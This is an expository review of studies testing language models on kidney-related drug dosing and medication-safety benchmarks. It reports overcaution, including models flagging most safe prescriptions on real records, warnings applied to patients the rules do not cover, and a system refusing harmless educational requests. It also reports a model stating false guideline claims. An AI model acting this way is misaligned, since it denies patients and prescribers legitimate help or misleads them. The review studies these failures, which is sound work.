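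One of the errors was in the CKD-EPI 2021 equation for eGFR. The equation divides creatinine by 0.7 for women and by 0.9 for men, but the code used 0.7 for men as well. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9, this makes the result too low by a constant factor:

(0.7 / 0.9)^1.2 ≈ 0.74

A man with a true eGFR of 40 would get a result of about 30. On any question where this error affected the answer key, a model could have earned the point only by repeating it.

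Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the benchmark's answers in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. The benchmark's creators had used GPT-4 to extract values from the notes, and errors remained after medical professionals reviewed those values. Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and a calculator program, work out each answer again without seeing the original. They estimate that in at least 27% of cases, the original answer was wrong or the note did not contain enough information to give one.

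Three physicians then worked through 50 of the cases where the old and new answers differed. Their results matched the new answers in 37 cases and the original answers in 10. These cases were among the most disputed, so the proportions do not describe the whole benchmark. The physicians disagreed with the new answers in 13 cases, which shows that the new key has errors too.

The faulty answer key lowered the scores of good models. In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models that could search the web and run code. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and the same responses scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new ones. By October 2026, *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) was using a corrected release of the benchmark as its main test.

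### Giving the model the formula

Doctors rarely calculate kidney function from memory, and Krohn-Grimberghe argues that a test should not require models to do so. The audit therefore compared the usual question with an "open-book" version that included the formula, the units and the definition of each value. It used two mid-range models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI:

| Model | Without the formula | With the formula | Cases |
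|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 51.9% | 81.5% | 1,100 |
| GLM-4.7 | 36.0% | 85.5% | 275 |

The size of the gain is uncertain because both models could run Python code. The older GLM-4.6V may have run code more often, which could explain why it did better than its successor when neither was given the formula. But both models scored above 80% once they had the formula, so failure to recall it caused much of their earlier difficulty.

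Krohn-Grimberghe then gave GPT-5.2-Thinking, with web search and other tools, the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had still failed. It solved 140. Together with the 902 cases that GLM-4.6V had solved with the formula and extra instructions, this gives a score of 94.7%. The audit attributes 29 of the 58 remaining failures to the model, and counting the other 29, which are disputed, as correct raises the score to 97.4%. GPT-5.2-Thinking's own assessment helped decide which failures were the benchmark's fault. Both scores are estimates of what GPT-5.2-Thinking could achieve, because it was not tested on the 902 easier cases.

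The small model that Wang, Yan and colleagues trained for the task scored 51.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 74% without the special training. The audit mistakenly gives 74% as the score of a specially trained model when it reports that open-book prompting did better.

Models without a calculator program still made arithmetic errors. In one case, GLM-4.7 calculated 0.9938^53, the age term in the eGFR equation for a 53-year-old patient, as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. This error alone is too small to matter, since it would change an eGFR of 33 to about 33.2. But according to the audit, several such errors in one calculation can push the answer outside the 5% margin.

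Errors in extracting values from the patient's note are harder to fix than arithmetic errors. When Wang, Xia and colleagues gave a small Llama model the right formulas and let it run code, its arithmetic errors fell by 83%, but its extraction errors fell by only 21%. If the model takes the wrong creatinine value from the note, the result will be wrong even if the code calculates correctly.

### Which creatinine?

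One case in the March 2026 audit shows how a model can choose the wrong value even though it has read the note correctly. The patient is a man of 51 who weighs 49 kg. His record has two creatinine results before his surgery:

| Date | Setting | Creatinine | CrCl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2016 | Outpatient clinic | 1.0 mg/dL | 60.6 mL/min |
| 3 August 2016 | Emergency department | 2.0 mg/dL | 30.3 mL/min |

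The benchmark requires values from the first day of admission, so the correct creatinine is 2.0. GLM-4.7 used 1.0 and got a CrCl twice as high. Asked when the patient was first admitted, it gave the date of the clinic visit, but added that this was an outpatient visit and that he went to the emergency department later. The model had found both visits and their dates, but it treated the clinic visit as an admission.

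The difference would change a prescription. The US label for nitrofurantoin rules the drug out below 60, so the man is just above the limit at 60.6 but below it at 30.3.

Krohn-Grimberghe then added instructions for the model to list every visit in order, choose the first emergency or inpatient one, and use only that visit's values unless one was missing. With these instructions, a model gave the right answer, 30.28. It used the weight from the July visit because the August visit had none, and its output included this explanation. Across the whole test, however, the instructions barely helped. GLM-4.6V rose from 81.5% to 82.0%, while GLM-4.7 fell from 85.5% to 84.0%.

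The rule about the first admission exists to give each question a single answer. A prescriber would not follow it, because setting a dose today requires the latest result and the trend. This man's creatinine had doubled in six days. If it was still rising, his kidneys were filtering less than the formula's estimate of 30.3, and that figure would be too high to use for dosing.

Khandekar and colleagues acknowledge that the first day of admission can be hard to identify in notes that cover several visits. The physicians who worked with Ye and colleagues found the same problem. Many notes covered weeks or months, and the questions did not specify whether to use the value at arrival, at the worst point or at discharge, so two careful doctors could give different answers.

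### Hospital alerts in the Netherlands

Studies of dosing advice usually give the model an estimate of kidney function, so it does not have to search a record or calculate the estimate itself. These studies test whether the model can find the right dosing band and adjust the dose.

In an early study, *Poor performance of ChatGPT in clinical rule-guided dose interventions in hospitalized patients*, van Nuland, Snoep and colleagues (2024) collected two weeks of kidney-related alerts from a Dutch hospital's prescribing software, 172 alerts for 80 patients. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, each alert and compared its advice with an expert panel's. Each answer was rated as correct and identical to the panel's, correct but different, or incorrect.

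Each alert had two versions. The short version gave only the eGFR, the drug and its dose. The detailed version added the patient's age and sex, the reason for admission, the diagnosis, the earlier kidney function and the cause of the decline. Van der Linden and van Nuland, in *Comparative evaluation of ChatGTP-4o and ChatGTP-3.5*, later repeated the test with GPT-4o:

| Model and question | Correct and identical | Correct but different | Incorrect |
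|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, short | 19.9% | 26.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-3.5, detailed | 16.7% | 16.0% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o, short | 41.3% | 18.6% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, detailed | 39.0% | 12.2% | 48.8% |

GPT-4o gave the panel's exact advice about twice as often as GPT-3.5, but it was still wrong on two in five of the short questions and nearly half of the detailed ones. The exact improvement is hard to measure because the first study excluded answers in which ChatGPT gave no definite dose, while GPT-4o's percentages appear to be calculated from all 172 alerts.

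Both models did worse when given more information about the patient. The studies did not test why. Details irrelevant to the dose may have led the models to make errors, or the extra information may have made the task harder because the right dose depended on more than the eGFR.

In one example from the follow-up, a patient with an eGFR of 45 takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The reply to the short question was to reduce this to 1,000 mg a day. In the detailed version, the patient is an 88-year-old woman with a broken hip, whose eGFR has dropped from 70 to 45 because of dehydration. The reply again recommended 1,000 mg a day. It called her "male" and did not mention that her kidneys might recover once she had fluids, that the dose would then need another check, or that metformin could be paused while her kidney function was unstable.

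### Older patients with long drug lists

Pharmacists at Leipzig University tested longer drug lists in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026). They used the discharge medicines of 100 patients from a geriatric hospital, who took 11.4 drugs on average. They gave ChatGPT with GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the research assistant Scite each patient's kidney function and full drug list, and asked whether and how the doses should change. They asked every question in German and English, and again eight days later, which produced 1,600 answers in October 2024.

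A pharmacist graded each answer with a new scale, the AI Quality Output Score (AQUOS). It has a maximum of 21 points, which the study converts to 100%:

- up to 4 points each for completeness, giving references, the suitability of the references, the correct dose recommendation and the accuracy of the dose
- 1 point for advising the reader to consult a professional, monitor the patient or consider the individual case
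- deductions for unnecessary information, wrong medical terms and unsuitable language

Only 8 of the 21 AQUOS points concern the dose, and another 8 concern references. An answer with wrong doses but full marks on everything else would score 62%, which is also the most that an answer with perfect doses but no references could score. An AQUOS score therefore cannot show how often a chatbot recommended the right dose.

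ChatGPT had the highest median score, 76.2% in English, and Gemini had the lowest, 42.9% in German. Scores for individual answers ranged from −19.0% to 95.2%, with negative scores possible because of deductions.

#### Kidney function and number of drugs

Scores tended to fall as kidney function declined. The correlation was −0.22 for ChatGPT, −0.26 for Copilot and −0.36 for Scite, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfectly steady fall. These correlations are weak to moderate, and in English, Copilot and Gemini both scored slightly higher on average for severely reduced kidney function than for moderately reduced function.

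The study also rated how much harm each answer could do if a doctor followed it. Possible harm rose as kidney function fell, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 for ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite. For patients with severely reduced function, all four chatbots' answers were rated as mildly harmful on average. Only eight patients were in that group, and none had kidney failure, so the study provides the least evidence on the patients for whom a wrong dose is most dangerous.

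Scores also tended to be lower when there were more drugs, but the study reports a significant overall correlation only for Scite (−0.24). A longer list gives a chatbot more doses to check and more chances to leave one out. The study did not count interactions between the drugs.

The prompts left out each patient's weight, diagnoses and cause of kidney problems. They gave kidney function in terms such as "a GFR of 62 ml/min" without naming the formula used, so the number could have been either a CrCl or an eGFR.

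#### Language and repetition

ChatGPT, Gemini and Scite scored up to 4.8% higher in English than in German. Copilot's median score was the same in both languages. The researchers suggest that the models had more English than German text in their training data.

No chatbot's overall score changed significantly when the questions were asked again after eight days, and the study describes the answers as "highly reproducible". However, two answers can get the same score while recommending different doses. Scores for some individual items did change. For patients on 10 to 14 drugs, Gemini's points for the correct dose recommendation in English differed by 16.9% between the two rounds, and its rating for possible harm differed by 12.5%.

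### Acute kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a loss of kidney function over hours or days. It is one of the hardest situations for dosing because the usual formulas no longer work well. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (October 2026), in *User Beware*, tested six chatbots on three invented cases, all with an infection that needed an antibiotic:

- a woman of 25 with acute kidney injury who had passed no urine for 24 hours and needed cefepime
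- a boy of 11 on continuous kidney replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis that runs day and night, who also needed cefepime
- a girl of 2 on a very intensive form of the same therapy who needed meropenem

The woman's creatinine was 3.0 mg/dL, up from 1.5 the day before. At her weight of 60 kg, the Cockcroft-Gault formula gives a CrCl of 27 mL/min, or 54 with the previous day's result. Both estimates are far too high, because she was producing no urine and her kidneys were clearing almost nothing. A prescriber has to notice this and not rely on the formula.

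Between July and September 2025, six investigators gave the cases to free versions of ChatGPT (on GPT-5), Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Perplexity and OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, though two investigators used Copilot through their institutions' subscriptions. The prompts also stated how much antibiotic had to stay in the blood to control the bacteria. The researchers compared the answers with the doses in Lexicomp and with their own recommendations, which they had agreed on beforehand from the literature and their clinical experience.

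| Chatbot | Agreement with the researchers | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation in daily dose on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 126% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 108% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 469% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 248% |

Average agreement with the researchers was 63%, and some of the disagreements were dangerous. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was passing no urine, and too much cefepime can damage the nervous system.

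Experts also disagree about doses in such cases, and often give a range instead of a single dose. The same answers from Claude had 69.3% agreement with the researchers' recommendations but only 27.7% with Lexicomp. An answer that differs from the answer key may therefore still be reasonable. The researchers had time to review the literature and discuss each case, so their recommendations are a higher standard than what one doctor could work out at the bedside.

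#### The same question, another dose

The same chatbot can give the same person different doses, which disagreement among experts cannot explain. For each chatbot, one investigator entered every case three times, each time in a new browser session. The difference between the highest and lowest daily dose, divided by the lowest, ranged from 0 to 1000%. At 1000%, the highest dose is 11 times the lowest.

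This happens because chatbots usually choose each next word partly at random from a set of likely ones. When the training text contains one standard answer, the random choices make little difference. For a child on dialysis, there may be several published doses but no standard one, so a different early word can lead to a different prescription. Claude sometimes declined to recommend a dose, and its 108% excludes those replies.

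The Leipzig study found that scores were stable across repetitions, but it mostly covered common drugs in patients with mild or moderate kidney problems, and it compared average scores instead of the doses themselves. Hambrick and colleagues compared doses, but in only three difficult cases with a few repetitions each. These two studies therefore leave it unclear how much doses vary for an ordinary patient with several diseases.

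#### The meropenem answer

Many of the answers included equations for how the body clears a drug. ChatGPT used them most often, in 83% of its answers, and half of its answers agreed with the researchers'. OpenEvidence never used them. Its answers agreed with the researchers' most often, and every one cited real sources.

In one answer about the two-year-old girl, Claude began with a correct calculation. The dialysis rate in the question was 8,000 mL per hour for a standard body surface of 1.73 m², and the girl's body surface was 0.3 m²:

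8,000 × 0.3 / 1.73 ≈ 1,390 mL per hour

It then used suitable equations and a published model of how the body handles meropenem. But it recommended 320 to 400 mg a day as a continuous infusion without showing how it reached that dose. For a 10 kg child, this is 32 to 40 mg/kg a day, which might be too little to treat an infection. The researchers recommended 80 to 120 mg/kg a day.

Claude also converted its daily dose to 13 to 17 mg/kg per hour, but the correct figure is 1.3 to 1.7. Dividing 320 to 400 mg by 24 hours gives 13 to 17 mg per hour for the whole child, so the answer appears to have the right number with the wrong unit. A nurse who set the pump to 13 to 17 mg/kg per hour would give the girl about 3,200 to 4,000 mg a day, which is ten times Claude's own daily dose and far above the 800 to 1,200 mg the researchers recommended.

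## Do models apply a safety rule only to the patients it fits?

Most drug-safety rules apply only to certain patients. Under the Beers Criteria, for example, older patients should avoid nitrofurantoin when their creatinine clearance (CrCl) is below 30 mL/min. A model that links nitrofurantoin to risk in kidney disease can still answer wrongly if it doesn't check whether the rule covers the patient. In a test published in August 2026, most of the 28 models were better at giving a warning that applied than at leaving out one that did not.

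### Counterfactual pairs

A question about one fixed patient cannot show whether a model made that check. The 79-year-old woman in the earlier example has a CrCl of 26. A model that compares this with the cutoff of 30 will advise her against nitrofurantoin, but so will one that warns every patient with kidney disease, and both will score a point.

A counterfactual pair adds a second version of the case, with one patient fact changed so that the right answer changes too. If the woman's creatinine were 0.8 mg/dL instead of 1.6, her CrCl would be 52 and the Beers limit would not apply. The version with a CrCl of 26 tests whether the model applies a safety rule when the patient meets its condition (rule activation), and the version with a CrCl of 52 tests whether it withdraws the rule when the patient does not (rule deactivation).

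A model that always warns, or one that never does, would answer half of these questions correctly but would never get both versions of a case right. The share of pairs with both answers right is therefore a much better measure of whether a model uses the patient's details.

*Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may miss a contraindication because the fact was absent from its training text, not because the model reasons badly. The paper compares how often Wikipedia, research abstracts and official labels mention the uses and the contraindications of 574 drugs. Missing text cannot explain the opposite error, in which a model has learned a warning but applies it to a patient it doesn't fit.

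### MedPIC-Bench

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, introduced a benchmark of such pairs called MedPIC-Bench. They took its rules from four sources:

- the 2023 Beers Criteria
- the US labelling rule for drugs in pregnancy and breastfeeding
- the Australian regulator's database of medicines in pregnancy
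- the 2025 KIDs List of drugs that may be unsuitable for children

The researchers kept only recommendations that depend on a stated patient fact, such as age, kidney function or another drug. A language model drafted a record of each rule, listing the drug, the patients covered, the condition, the action and any exceptions, and the researchers then checked every field against the source. Scripts turned the records into multiple-choice questions. The wrong options were other drugs from the source tables or common drugs that did not trigger the rule. Experts reviewed every question and discarded those that were ambiguous or that they still disagreed about after discussion. Their initial agreement on which questions were valid was 85.3%.

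The benchmark has 467 questions. In 284, the patient is fixed and the model has to follow the guideline. The other 183 are counterfactual questions, which include 89 linked pairs. The models saw the two halves of each pair separately, with no sign that they were linked. For each question, the models wrote a short rationale and then chose one or more options, which the researchers scored by exact match.

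Average accuracy fell from 63.6% on the fixed cases to 45.1% on the counterfactual ones, and all 28 models did worse. Activation accuracy averaged 57.7% and deactivation accuracy 37.1%. On average, models got both halves right in only 20.0% of pairs. The table shows some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Fixed cases | Counterfactual cases | Activation | Deactivation | Both halves of a pair |
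|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 | 77.9 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 61.8 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.3 | 56.8 | 67.6 | 50.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6 | 48.1 | 62.0 | 35.3 | 21.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.6 | 51.4 | 76.1 | 32.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 44.8 | 63.4 | 27.9 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 33.3 | 53.5 | 10.3 | 5.6 |

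Gemini 3.1 Pro did best but still failed more than half of the pairs. It was one of only three models that did better on deactivation than on activation, and the other two, both small medical models, scored about 40% or less on each. Its deactivation score was 50 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so the weakness can shrink quickly between versions, but GPT-5.2 scored 19 points lower on deactivation than the older GPT-5.

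Medical training raised Gemma-3-27B's scores but barely changed the gap between activation and deactivation. MedGemma-27B, a medical version of the model, scored about 22 points higher on both. The 12 medical models averaged 38.3% on counterfactual questions, compared with 45.5% for the nine general open models, but the groups also differ in model size and design.

#### Which facts cause trouble

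Accuracy on counterfactual questions depended heavily on which kind of fact changed:

| Fact that changes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 84.5% |
| Kidney or dose threshold | 51.5% |
| Age threshold | 46.8% |
| Another drug | 39.1% |
| A combination of clinical facts | 37.7% |
| A disease or other condition | 30.0% |

Hou and colleagues attribute the high score for pregnancy to its direct link with a familiar contraindication. Models did worse when a fact about the patient narrowed a broad warning or created an exception to it. This is a problem for patients with several diseases, whose prescriptions depend most on other diseases, other drugs and combinations of facts. Even the seven proprietary models averaged only 42.9% on cardiology questions.

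#### Other explanations for the gap

The fixed and counterfactual questions cover different mixtures of rules, so some of the 18.5-point fall may reflect harder rules. The linked pairs largely avoid this problem because both questions in a pair use the same rule. In 67 pairs that match an activation question with a deactivation question, when models got only one of the two right, it was the activation question more than twice as often as the deactivation question.

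The answer format may also contribute, because the right answer to a deactivation question can be "None of the above". A model that rarely picks this option in any multiple-choice test would do badly for reasons unrelated to medicine. The models' written rationales give some evidence of how much of the problem is medical.

### The tramadol case

In one question, a 73-year-old man has a CrCl of 52 and chronic low back pain that non-opioid painkillers do not control well enough. The question asks which painkiller needs a lower dose because of his kidney function, and the options are acetaminophen, codeine, hydrocodone, immediate-release tramadol and "None of the above". The rule behind the question is to reduce the dose of immediate-release tramadol when CrCl is below 30, so the right answer is "None of the above".

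Lingshu-32B, a medical model, began its rationale with his CrCl of 52, went through the options and marked "None of the above" as correct. In the last lines, however, it added that people with moderate kidney impairment should take less tramadol to avoid a build-up of the drug, and its final answer was tramadol.

Hou and colleagues found the same disconnect between mentioning a fact and using it in many wrong answers to deactivation questions. The changed fact appeared in 85.6% of these responses, but in 69.8% the model still selected the same drug, so most of the errors did not come from overlooking the patient's details. Lingshu-32B also readily picked "None of the above" at first, so the answer format does not explain its errors.

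A warning that the benchmark counts as wrong may be right under another source. For example, a model that used the US label's stricter limit for nitrofurantoin would be marked wrong on a question based on the Beers limit. The tramadol question does not specify the Beers Criteria. That omission does not justify Lingshu-32B's answer, which mentioned no other limit and contradicted the model's own earlier conclusion, but differences between sources could account for some of the other errors.

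### Kidney failure, where the guideline stops

Every MedPIC-Bench answer rests on a published recommendation. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, tested what models do where the guideline gives none. They used 100 invented patients with chronic kidney disease and asked four models to find missing treatments from three groups of kidney-protecting drugs:

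- SGLT2 inhibitors, which are diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys
- finerenone, which slows kidney damage in people with type 2 diabetes
- renin–angiotensin system (RAS) inhibitors, which include ACE inhibitors such as ramipril

Seventy-five of the patients lacked one or two of these treatments, for a total of 105 missing treatments, and the other 25 lacked none. Each model reviewed every patient three times on 3 May 2026.

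KDIGO recommends starting a RAS inhibitor in patients with protein in the urine only if their eGFR is 15 or higher. Below 15, it neither recommends nor discourages starting one. The researchers included 20 patients with an eGFR below 15, nine of them on dialysis, and set their own rule, which the models did not see. They counted the drug as missing unless the record contained a reason against it, such as potassium above 5.5.

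| Model | All missing treatments found | Found when the 20 cases are left out | RAS inhibitor suggested, eGFR below 15, no dialysis | RAS inhibitor suggested, on dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 97.1% | 100% | 11 of 11 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 100% | 11 of 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 98.8% | 1 of 11 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0% | 96.5% | 2 of 11 | 0 of 9 |

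The four models' overall sensitivity ranged from 80% to 97%, and nearly all of the difference comes from 20 patients, for whom they gave very different advice. A hospital that replaced GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro would get almost the same reviews for most kidney patients, but the opposite advice for most of those with an eGFR below 15 who are not on dialysis.

The high scores for SGLT2 inhibitors and finerenone are weak evidence of medical knowledge, because the prompt gave the models the limits for both. For RAS inhibitors, it included only the fact that they are indicated in kidney disease with protein in the urine.

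#### From failure to policy

The researchers reinterpreted these results between May and November 2026. Their preprint, *Boundary-Specific Failure Modes and Safety Trade-offs of Large Language Models*, presented the differences as failure modes. During peer review, they reread all 48 responses in which a model did not suggest a RAS inhibitor for one of the 20 patients, and found that every response gave a reason. GPT-5.4 withheld the drug only from patients on dialysis, because slowing kidney disease is no longer the aim once dialysis has begun. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1 also withheld it from most of the other patients, citing high potassium or the risk of sudden kidney injury.

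The published paper therefore treats the differences as policies that doctors could defend, and warns against taking a lower score to mean that a model is less safe. This is the better reading, because the only rule the models broke was one the researchers had made up. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model at withdrawing warnings in MedPIC-Bench, was among the most cautious when no published limit existed.

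DeepSeek R1 gave a false reason in two responses, claiming that KDIGO recommends stopping or avoiding these drugs when dialysis starts. Across all 100 patients, 18% of DeepSeek R1's reviews contained a factual error about drugs or guidelines, compared with 9% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 drafted the scoring of all the answers, including its own, before a nephrologist made the final decisions, so its error-free result needs an independent check.

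Repeating a question sometimes changed the answer too. The three reviews of a patient listed the same missing treatments in 89% of cases for Grok 4.1 Fast but only 60% for DeepSeek R1.

### MedGuardBench and false alarms

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler decision, whether one prescription is safe for one patient. The benchmark, released in November 2026, has 5,001 invented cases covering 87 common drugs. Each case gives 20 facts about the patient, such as allergies, kidney function and current drugs, followed by the proposed prescription. The model has to label the prescription safe or unsafe and mark which of 17 kinds of risk apply.

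This test is useful for measuring false alarms because about half of its safe cases are near misses, which look dangerous. The patient might have mild kidney impairment that needs no dose change, or the doctor might have already lowered the dose correctly. If every safe patient were healthy, a model could score well by treating any disease in the profile as a danger.

Claude wrote the cases from drug reference texts, and five medical students reviewed 507 of them. The final test used 729 cases about 11 drugs that did not appear in the training cases. The researchers tested small and medium-sized open models, first as released and then, for all but the largest, after training on the benchmark. The trained versions in this table had learned to write down a check of the patient's details for each kind of risk before giving a verdict:

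| Model | Unsafe cases flagged, untrained | Safe cases flagged, untrained | Unsafe cases flagged, trained | Safe cases flagged, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 10.0% | 97.1% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.2% | 15.0% | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.1% | 33.4% | not trained | not trained |
| MedGemma-4B | 92.3% | 38.6% | 97.4% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% | 47.7% | 97.4% | 9.7% |

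Among these untrained models, those that caught more dangerous prescriptions also flagged more safe ones. They differed mainly in how readily they warned. The test included no large proprietary models, so it does not show whether GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would follow the same pattern.

#### Taking the patient away

The researchers also left the profile blank to see whether the models used it. The untrained Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell only from 82.3% to 81.2%, and they concluded that untrained models make little use of the profile. However, the prompt still contained a short description of the case, which may repeat the decisive facts. In one example, the description includes the patient's age and his use of both warfarin and aspirin, which is enough information to spot the bleeding risk.

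Swapping in another patient's profile cut the same model's accuracy to 61.8%, so it did respond to the profile's contents. The drop does not measure how many mistakes the model made, because the researchers scored its answers against the original patient's answer key, which may be wrong for the new patient. With a blank profile, the trained version still caught nearly all the dangers, but its false alarms rose from 17.1% to 55.7% because it could no longer tell which prescriptions were safe.

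#### Real patients

The low false-alarm rates did not carry over to real patient data. Khosravi and colleagues took records from FAERS (US reports of suspected side effects), NHANES (a US health survey) and MIMIC-IV (a hospital database), and used fixed rules to label each prescription safe or unsafe. This table shows the share of safe prescriptions that two of the models flagged:

| Cases | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Qwen3-4B, trained | Qwen3-14B, untrained | Qwen3-14B, trained |
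|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGuardBench | 10.0% | 17.1% | 15.0% | 7.2% |
| FAERS | 37.9% | 94.3% | 67.4% | 95.6% |
| NHANES | 43.7% | 89.3% | 57.7% | 90.7% |
| MIMIC-IV | 58.8% | 92.9% | 57.5% | 97.9% |

The trained Qwen3-14B was the most accurate model on the invented cases, at 94.5%, but it flagged more than nine in ten safe prescriptions in every set of real records. Its balanced accuracy on those records, the average of its scores on unsafe and safe cases, was 51% to 53%. Flagging every case would score 50%. Both models raised far more false alarms on real records after training than before.

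Khosravi and colleagues suggest that the models learned from simple invented profiles to treat any extra detail as a risk. They also point out that the fixed rules may miss real dangers, so some of the "false" alarms may be justified and the false-alarm rates are upper limits. Even so, a model that flags nearly every prescription does not help a prescriber find the dangerous ones.

### When two sources give different limits

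In the tests above, the models had to recall most of the rules. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Specifications Conflict*, put two conflicting rules in the prompt and recorded which one the model followed. They took 166 limits on kidney function or minimum age from US drug labels and paired each with an altered version. The patient always fell between the two limits. For example, one rule allowed a drug from age 12 and the other from age 17, and the question was whether a 14-year-old could take it.

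All nine models preferred the stricter rule, choosing it in 52% to 87% of their answers. This preference did not help them find the genuine rule, which they chose only 51% to 57% of the time, because the altered limit was stricter in about half of the cases and looser in the rest. Models that clearly preferred the stricter rule chose the genuine rule in 70% to 91% of cases when it was stricter, but in only 17% to 43% when it was looser.

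The models also chose the stricter side 55% to 68% of the time in 31 real disagreements between the US and European drug regulators. A cautious doctor given two unexplained limits and no chance to look anything up might do the same. These answers are not errors in themselves, but the tendency towards stricter limits could contribute to the failures in MedPIC-Bench.

### Is an unneeded warning the safer error?

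A missed interaction can kill a patient, while a prescriber can dismiss a needless warning in seconds. On this view, a model should warn whenever it is in doubt. The argument can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the danger applies to this patient, *H* the harm of missing it and *W* the harm of an unneeded warning. Warning is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

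If missing the danger is nine times as harmful as a needless warning, the model should warn whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. This justifies caution when the facts are uncertain, for example when a patient's creatinine may still be rising. But the man in the tramadol case has a stated CrCl of 52, and the rule applies only below 30. Under that rule, his chance of danger is zero, so the warning isn't justified however harmful a missed danger would be.

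The harm of an unneeded warning also varies greatly. One extra alert does little harm, although many of them cause alert fatigue. The harm is greater when the warning leads to a patient losing a useful treatment. The three drug groups in the kidney-disease benchmark reduce kidney and heart problems in suitable patients, and Yeh and colleagues note that too few of those patients receive them. A model that discourages the use of these drugs without good reason would make this undertreatment worse.

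The trade-press report *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* gives an example with the ACE inhibitor enalapril. Cough is a well-known side effect of ACE inhibitors, but this patient's cough had begun before the first dose. Some models still attributed the cough to the drug and recommended stopping it. A patient who followed this advice would lose a treatment they needed and still have the cough.

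Developers can create the same problem by applying safety checks too widely. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system that checked each drug against the patient's condition before writing documents such as patient leaflets. When the developers extended this check to every kind of task, the system's overall score fell by 13.8 percentage points in a 50-case trial because it refused harmless educational requests that mentioned drugs. *MDIA* also cites *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), in which the main failure was applying guidelines too rigidly to individual patients.

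A model can raise fewer false alarms without missing more unsafe prescriptions. On the invented cases in MedGuardBench, training cut Qwen3-8B's false alarms from 47.7% to 9.7%, and the model caught slightly more of the unsafe prescriptions. The models in MedPIC-Bench also missed dangers despite their extra warnings, failing an average of 42% of the activation questions, where the rule did apply.

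Models miss even more when the prompt doesn't name the risk to look for. *Frontier Large Language Models for Comprehensive Medication Review in CKD Patients* tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on open-ended medication reviews for 50 invented kidney patients who took 8 to 12 drugs each. Depending on the model, the reviews left out 22% to 48% of the safety-critical points. Across all five models, the reviews caught only 33% of the drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels.

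## Can models choose a full set of medicines during a hospital stay?

A hospital doctor often prescribes several drugs at once, and each drug, dose and route has to suit the patient's current condition. In a test published in May 2026, the best of 16 models chose exactly the right set just under half the time. Studies in which models wrote the drug list themselves also found dangerous recommendations.

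### Why a prescription is harder than its parts

If a model gets each of five independent choices right 90% of the time, it gets all five right only about 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59).

Critically ill patients take an average of 13 to 20 drugs at a time, as Yang, Hu and colleagues note in *Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of large language model performance* (2025). A model with the same accuracy per drug would get all 13 right 25% of the time and all 20 right 12% of the time.

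A model's choices for a patient depend on many of the same facts, so one mistake can cause several errors. For the 79-year-old woman with a urinary infection, a model that used her eGFR of 33 instead of her CrCl of 26 could get both her spironolactone and her antibiotic dose wrong. When errors are concentrated in fewer patients like this, the chance of a fully correct prescription is higher than the 59% for independent errors. If the model always got either all five choices right or all five wrong, the chance would be 90%.

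The choices also affect each other, so a model can make choices that are each reasonable and still write a harmful prescription. Trimethoprim, ramipril and spironolactone may each suit her, but not all three together, because each can raise her potassium. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *RealICU* that models in intensive care often recognised part of a syndrome and recommended the whole usual set of treatments before ruling out contraindications.

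### How RxEval works

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,547 multiple-choice questions about 584 patients in the hospital database MIMIC-IV. Earlier benchmarks usually gave a model the diagnosis codes for a whole hospital stay and asked for every class of drug the patient received. This merges decisions that have little in common. In MIMIC-IV, the drugs that doctors prescribed at two different moments of the same stay overlapped by only about 5% on average.

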